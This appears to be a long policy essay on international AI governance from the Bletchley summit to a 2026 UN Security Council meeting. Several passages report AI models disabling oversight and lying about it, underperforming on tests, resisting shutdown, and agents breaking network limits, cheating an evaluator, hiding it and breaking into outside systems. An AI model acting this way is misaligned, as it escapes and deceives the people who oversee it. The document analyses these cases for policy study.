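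The governments did not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely it was. They promised to study the danger, write policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again. This probably made it easier for the United States and China to accept the same sentence, which Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also accepted.

On the second day, a smaller group without China or India met AI companies to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given Britain's new AI safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The more durable product of Bletchley was the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review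 that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and made innovation and inclusivity official goals alongside safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces what leaders and ministers agreed. The leaders referred to a "broad range of risks" but did not name any severe risk.

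Their ministers were much more precise the next day, writing that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They saw a similar risk in a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Including "propensity" meant that the text covered what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. No other text from the four summits describes loss of control so exactly. Only four of the 19 numbered paragraphs discuss severe risks. In them, governments planned to work with companies and researchers to set the thresholds above which a risk would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France.

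China took part in person but signed neither text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives no reason and says the government looks forward to further engagement with China. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

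On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the full text, sets out what the framework had to contain. The company would assess the risks of its models, including before release, and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable". It would explain how it planned to stay below those thresholds. If it could not, it committed "not to develop or deploy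 a model or system at all". It would also report publicly on how it was implementing these commitments, but could withhold sensitive information.

On paper, this was a promise to stop, made 14 months after the leading companies had ignored the Future of Life Institute's request for a pause. Unlike the requested pause, it let each company choose its own threshold and judge whether it had crossed it. Bengio welcomed the promise but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In the same release, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, welcomed the industry's growing focus on misinformation, data security and bias, although the document he had signed was about severe risks.

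Most of the original signatories missed at least part of the deadline, which fell at the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the promises, named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them a week later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six include all three Chinese signatories but also Mistral, which is based in Paris, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem is not specific to China.

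Still, the commitments had some effect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul. Most of the other companies did not. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some companies would presumably have written one anyway, but a public promise with a date probably made them do it sooner.

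The twelve companies' frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues assessed them. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic's the highest at 34 and Cohere's the lowest at 8. Low scores may be normal in such a young field, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

The frameworks are especially weak on the points most important to the promise to stop. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. On major decisions like pausing development, most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

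In February 2026 Anthropic, the top scorer, withdrew its promise to stop even if competitors did not. Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. They let a company's approach "evolve" if it publishes the change and the reasons, and Anthropic published both. But the Seoul promise to stop made no exception for competition, so a company that makes stopping depend on its rivals has abandoned much of what it agreed to.

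### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. Its aims were to advance the public interest and narrow the gap in access to AI between richer and poorer countries. The summit's statement has six priorities, including access, innovation, jobs and environmental sustainability.

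The statement has a short paragraph on safety. The signatories commended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. The word "risk" occurs nowhere else in the statement. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, which concerns concentration of power only in its commercial form. The statement, which China signed, does not mention the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

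JD Vance, the American vice-president, thought even this was the wrong subject. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the summit, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He had come to talk about opportunity. He made four points:

- American AI should remain the world's standard.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias.
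- It should create jobs.

Vance criticised the EU's digital rules at length and said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, which many of those companies' critics also suspect. The Spectator's *Read* quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting European-style precautionary regulation.

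The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. It had reportedly questioned the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. That would fit Vance's speech, in which he presented regulation and ideology as the main threats to AI.

Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A minister repeated this explanation in a July 2025 letter (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied that Britain was following Washington, telling reporters "This isn't about the US" (The Independent, *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'*, 2025).

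Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was not convinced by this. He told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. The statement leaves out national security, but it covered only civil uses of AI. Earlier summits had taken the same approach, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and Britain had organised the first of them.

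Britain's later conduct also weakens its explanation. A year after Paris, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and has little on security. This time the United States endorsed the text too. That does not prove that a wish to please the Americans led Britain to refuse in Paris, but the reason Britain gave is unlikely to be the only one.

### New Delhi

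The fourth meeting, which India called the AI Impact Summit, was the first in the global south (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The government wanted to show what AI could do for economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability, under the heading "People, Planet and Progress".

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), reproduced in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The nearest thing to a warning comes under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the participants note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without describing those aspects. As remedies, they mention voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, "appropriate policy frameworks" and a shared online collection of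 tools and benchmarks.

The United States, China and Britain all endorsed this text, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A declaration that all these governments can accept in the same week is unlikely to require much of any of them. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Whether the later summits abandoned safety

*Position* (2026), a paper on verifying safety claims, notes that the summits' names changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It treats this as one of several signs that official attention has moved away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release, though it adds that each change had its own cause. One cause was surely the change of government in Washington, since Vance would almost certainly not have signed the Bletchley text.

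*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), written before the Paris meeting, had instead recommended that the summits keep the governance of advanced AI as their only theme, or at least as a core track within a wider programme. Its reason was that many other bodies already dealt with AI in general.

Supporters of the change think the early summits were too narrow. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says India "widened the lens", and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The UN secretary-general has complained, in a speech on the United Nations website, that a few companies and countries are racing ahead while most developing nations are "left out in the cold". Bangladesh's government, which has no frontier developer to regulate, may reasonably care more about whether its schools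 and hospitals can afford AI than about when a Californian company should stop training a model.

This explains why governments added development to the agenda, but not why they took severe risk off it. Five developing countries, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley Park and even more specific wording in Seoul. The Bletchley text combined that warning with a promise to help poorer countries, so one text can cover both subjects. Wider membership also doesn't easily explain the missing thresholds. Governments had set themselves a deadline for work on thresholds, but the text they agreed when the deadline came did not mention that work.

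A better defence of the later summits, and a partly true one, is that work on severe risk continued in government testing institutes, scientific reports and legislation, where specialists can do more than a gathering of 80 countries. But summits are one of the few places where the American and Chinese governments endorse the same text, and they have not both endorsed a summit text that warns of catastrophe since Bletchley Park.

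### The G7 meeting at Evian

France had another chance to set the agenda in June 2026, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. On 17 June, the last day of the summit at Evian, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei joined Donald Trump and the other leaders to discuss AI, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that G7 leaders had held a formal session with business representatives only once before, with internet executives in 2011.

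Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this made dependence on American AI a leading topic of the discussions. The leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

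At Evian, the leaders returned only partly to severe risk. Their session covered cyberterrorism and threats to national security, which are mostly questions of misuse, and Bitter's account of it mentions neither loss of control nor biological weapons. The leaders agreed to share data and to work towards "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. This is closer to what ministers planned in Seoul than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts, but the core participants were only seven countries and the EU, and China is not in the G7. The leaders met a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the danger most of them had just experienced was that Washington could switch off a model they relied on.

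## International scientific panels and government safety institutes

The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 did not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Yet the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed a long scientific report on both subjects there the same week, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written one of the scientific report's forewords and called safety and security "critical priorities".

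Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs a newer scientific panel at the UN. Both groups judge evidence that other people have produced, and neither can regulate or inspect companies. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test the most capable models themselves, but usually only when developers let them.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

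The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one adviser for the second edition, released in February 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The 29 include China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), an interim report released three months earlier, listed 30 countries, so one seems to have left. Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, represented the Australian government.

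These advisers comment on drafts, but a team of more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl under Bengio, decides which comments to accept. The writers also hear from senior researchers, campaign groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers do not recommend policies.

Governments have more power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than over Bengio's report, because they approve the panel's best-known summaries line by line. No government can weaken Bengio's report that way. The disadvantage is that no government has approved its findings either, so a minister can praise the report in a foreword and then endorse a declaration that ignores it.

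Where experts disagree, the report describes their positions and tries to explain why they differ. Some of its contributors also disagree with each other. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, both expect AI to remain a normal technology. The other senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extinction, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. A disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor.

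The second edition focuses on risks from the most capable systems and drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN panel was going to cover wider effects.

### What the 2026 edition concludes about loss of control

The paper uses a strict definition of loss of control, in which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. It sets aside the slower process in which people hand over more and more decisions because they have come to rely on AI.

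According to the full 2026 edition, three conditions would have to be met:

- The AI has the ability to undermine human control.
- It has a tendency to use that ability harmfully.
- It works in a place that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or the power grid.

The evidence on ability came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their release. During one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of its alignment. If a model can tell when people are testing it, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Developers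 can penalise evasive behaviour in training, but this sometimes makes models better at escaping monitoring.

To explain harmful tendencies, the writers describe how a model can acquire a goal that nobody intended. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. In another experiment, training on feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Although an agent in a coin game is harmless, the experiments matter because they show how ordinary training can go wrong in ways that aren't visible during training.

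The third condition depends on people. The paper predicts that competition will push companies and governments to give AI more access and to cut safeguards that cost money or time.

The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of what they were doing and could not adapt to many unexpected obstacles. The report also noted that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It gave no probability for loss of control and found too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would lead to it.

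Some of this soon became outdated, because the report covers only evidence published before December 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing some tasks of four to eight hours without human help. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already written that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article introducing the first of two updates in 2025. The report seems not to have been updated since February 2026, so it doesn't cover the summer's incidents.

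### Where the experts split

Some experts think loss of control of AI could lead to human extinction. Others find this implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement seems to stem from different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

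This description is more useful than a survey average because it shows what would change people's minds. In the break-in at Hugging Face, staff ignored an alarm, so anyone who relies on monitoring also has to explain why people will act on what it finds.

The disagreement leaves governments with what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The report does not resolve the dilemma, but says that preparing for loss of control could require a lot of advance work, even though the likelihood, form and timing of such a loss are uncertain.

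### The UN's panel of 40

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The General Assembly also appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from every region. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

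Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, publish shorter briefs on new problems, and brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Their reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states discuss what to do. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

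The panel's mandate excludes military AI. This seriously limits its work on existential risk, because armed forces have strong reasons to give AI access to dangerous systems and to keep accidents secret. The panel also has no right to see documents or models, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators publish.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. Reporters focused on what the panel could not rule out. Le Poidevin of Reuters wrote that there were no guarantees AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Rudaw reported that there was no scientific guarantee it would remain under human control. These statements are weaker than they sound, because scientists can rarely guarantee that a powerful technology will never cause a disaster. Rudaw also reported a more specific finding, that some systems had resisted attempts to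 shut them down. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in two weeks after the preliminary report, so the panel had warned about loss of control before the public knew of the best-known example.

### "Unravelling"

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel published its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face. The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) described "current firewalls" as unravelling, but the panel more broadly doubted that safeguards designed today would still work once agents could understand and plan around them.

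A summary on the panel's website, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the main evidence. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. METR's investigation mostly covered one week in July, so the panel had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account for May and June.

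Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February report had listed nearly the same three conditions but concluded that current systems were not capable enough. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the UN panel defines loss of control more loosely. Under its definition, control is lost when people cannot reliably steer, constrain or halt an AI system that acts by itself. OpenAI arguably failed to constrain its agents reliably in July, but people regained control at a bearable cost, so the incident falls well short of the February definition. A government that quotes either body should say which definition it is using.

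The panel did not predict severe loss of control or estimate when it might happen. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable, and said that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

In the press release, the panel gives two interpretations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, leading the agents to break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. Better security would largely solve the first problem but would only give people more time to address the second.

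OpenAI has since moved towards the second interpretation. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company writes that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but now believes the cause was "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think this interpretation places too little responsibility on the company. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce the rules weakly. They want to know who built and ran the system, and what incentives those people had to be careful. They also object to the panel's language. The panel warns in its brief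 that words such as "goal" and "try" do not imply a humanlike mind, but later writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group.

They are right that the language goes beyond what anyone can learn from an agent's written messages. Their main remedy, making companies pay for the harm they cause, would also give developers a reason to be careful whether or not anyone settles the argument about extinction. But the panel points out that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover. The last problem is the hardest to solve, because a company cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, let alone for extinction. Holding a company responsible for an accident also doesn't explain the technical failure. An aircraft maker can be fully liable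 for a crash, and investigators still need to know why the wing came off.

### What government institutes add

Britain set up the first AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States followed almost immediately. Both employ technical staff who test models for dangerous abilities, especially in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British institute also studies whether models could escape human control and how easily users can bypass the models' safeguards, and it provides part of the secretariat for Bengio's International AI Safety Report.

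In one published set of tests, the British institute examined whether AI agents could copy themselves to new computers and keep running without permission, which would make them hard to switch off. The institute broke the process into smaller tasks and tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report reproduces results from 2025, in which the models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps. For example, models of the time could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks.

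The finding was reassuring in 2025 because an agent must complete every step to succeed, but it is less so now that the models in the chart, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, are several generations old. Such tests are most useful when an institute repeats them on each new model, which requires continued access.

The British institute's access to new American models is fragile. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October that Washington had dropped its request for American companies to withhold new models from the institute. The institute had therefore depended on the goodwill of both the companies and a foreign government, and Britain has no leading AI developer of its own to fall back on.

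The US government has more influence because the companies are on its territory. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. That month one version of it, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

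This shows a limit of testing before release, which protects the public from a product, while some of the most dangerous work happens earlier, inside the company. It doesn't mean the assessment was badly done, since OpenAI had loosened the model's restraints for its own test.

Outsiders also learn little about how the US government reaches its judgements. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). The government has good reasons to keep the details of a biological weapons test secret, but it is harder to see why the public should not know what level of danger would lead it to act.

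### New names in 2025

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and also began to assess the AI of rival countries. In an evaluation published that autumn, it judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek inferior to American ones in performance and security.

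Both name changes moved the emphasis towards misuse and national security. The American change also signalled to companies that the centre was there to help them, in line with JD Vance's speech in Paris. But the new names did not reliably indicate what the two governments would do. The British institute continued to study loss of control, and a year after dropping the word "safety", the US government was asking companies to restrict new models.

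Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of the institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The members compare methods and have run joint tests, so that a result in one country means the same in another. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model. It too has since replaced "safety" in its name, with "measurement, evaluation and science".

Other institutes try to steer research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came from a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026, sets out which scientific problems most need work and gives more attention to autonomous agents than the year before. Organising such meetings is one way a small country without a leading AI developer can influence the field.

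### Can a panel led by Bengio be neutral?

Bengio signed the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the call to prohibit superintelligence. On 16 September 2026 he told the news agency AFP (2026), "We're losing control." Five days later the UN panel published its brief with him as co-chair, and two days after that he addressed the Security Council. He also has his own research programme at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. The International AI Safety Report includes this approach in its list of promising directions. It is one of many on the list, but a critic could fairly ask who decided to include it.

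The formal safeguards include nominated advisers, outside reviewers, a ban on policy recommendations and, at the UN, members appointed by the General Assembly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the UN panel "fully independent" in July, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). But several of these rules protect scientists from governments, whereas the complaint is about the chair. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text of the International AI Safety Report. People like Narayanan and Kapoor are a better protection against him, because they can object to a biased draft and, if the writers ignore them, say so in public. On the UN panel, he has a co-chair and 38 other colleagues.

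Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the UN panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links make "fully independent" an overstatement, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding. It is also not obvious which way they would influence the panel, since the brief was unflattering to OpenAI. The panel would be easier to defend if it published its members' interests in full.

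Readers can also compare Bengio's own statements with what his colleagues have agreed to publish. The February report concluded that AI could not yet escape human control, and in September the UN panel declined to put a probability on severe loss of control. Both are much more cautious than "We're losing control". The sentence about safeguards "unravelling", which comes from the press release, is closer to his own way of speaking.

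## The UN Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which had published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clem Delangue spoke after him. Unlike the AI summits or the Human Rights Council, the Security Council can make decisions that every UN member has to obey. Altman and Amodei, who head two leading AI developers, asked for international rules, but the United States, which has more power over both companies than any other government, refused.

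### Why France called the meeting

France held the council's monthly rotating presidency in September. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and later explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents that summer, although both companies had promised to secure them better. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, he described how several versions of Claude had entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. He thought it would be naive to assume that outsiders knew about every incident.

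According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public software library, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

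France also had to explain why the matter fell within the council's remit, since no state had attacked another. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That argument concerns misuse, whereas the accidents that prompted the meeting were failures of control. The council has no settled view on whether a company's loss of control over its software can threaten international peace.

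The meeting took place during the week when heads of state and government address the UN General Assembly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five in 2022. Days before the speeches, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". Like Volker Türk before him, he used "existential" loosely, since inequality can ruin many lives without threatening humanity's survival. The day before the council meeting, he warned of "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose their own targets, which is a different problem from a model that escapes a test.

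### Bengio asks for licences

A French official announced the order of speakers the day before the meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Bengio and Altman spoke in the chamber, and Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

Bengio published his text as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating, and that a human who did these things would have committed crimes. He responded to suspicions of a marketing stunt by saying that many independent experts had validated the behaviour. "Many" is too strong for the Hugging Face case, in which three outsiders examined part of the evidence at OpenAI.

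He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as global threats. His remedies were more specific than those of anyone else who spoke:

- Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy.
- Governments would license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy.
- Developers would have to carry liability insurance.
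- They would also have to report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting system.

The insurance requirement would give companies a reason to be careful, because an insurer would charge a reckless developer more. It would do less to prevent the worst outcomes, which no insurer could cover.

Bengio also disputed the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. He said the race was the result of choices the companies had made and "not a law of nature." The companies had said they would slow down if they could. Bengio told the council that they could, but that it should not count on them to do so.

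Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", which is stronger than anything the scientific panel had published. He also proposed licensing on his own behalf, since the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. Diplomats who knew him mainly as the panel's co-chair could easily have mistaken his views for the panel's.

### What the two developers offered

Altman told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The test would be demanding if someone other than the company applied it. The essay OpenAI's chief scientist published earlier that month suggests that no lab could yet pass it.

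His requests to governments were milder. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn each other. These measures would help people find out what AI can do and what has gone wrong, but they wouldn't stop a company from building anything. But he also said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments must shape them, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

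Altman's view of the race was closer to Bengio's than Bengio's speech implied. He denied that competition prevented OpenAI from slowing down and said it had done so unilaterally before. The company's September pause was under way as he spoke. However, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders called for a slower pace. If Altman and Bengio are both right that companies can slow down alone, competition does little to excuse a company that fails to do so.

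Amodei came closest to speaking of existential risk. He told the council that AI, if people handled it badly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He said this could happen if people used AI to develop biological weapons, or if its capabilities accelerated beyond its developers' ability to control them. He also discussed the benefits, citing a molecular discovery by Anthropic that might provide a new way to edit genes.

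Amodei proposed that states cooperate in three areas, starting with the easiest. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was a system that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify whether others were keeping their commitments. The third was common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security.

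The order makes political sense, but the first item would add little without the second. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned states from developing such weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and still ran a huge secret programme. A promise not to use AI for this purpose would be even harder to check, because the same model can help design both vaccines and viruses.

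Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. He may well have meant it, but a promise made in a speech is no more binding than the written promise to stop that the company had withdrawn in February.

### Delangue and the missing Chinese companies

Delangue, who ran the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into, told the council that the biggest risk was instead the "asymmetry of powerful AI". He meant that attackers might have better AI than defenders, and that a few companies or countries might have far better AI than the rest. In Bengio's terms, Delangue's main concern was concentration of power.

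He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. After the July break-in, these would have let any competent researcher check OpenAI's account. Traces can also contain working methods of attack, so someone would have to decide what to remove before publication, and Xinhua did not report in its summary who that would be. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI to spread control over the technology. This fits both his argument about asymmetry and his business, since Hugging Face hosts open models. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's fear of biological weapons, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

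Delangue objected to science-fiction imagery and to describing AI as if it were a person, saying that this frightens the public and should not drive decisions. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

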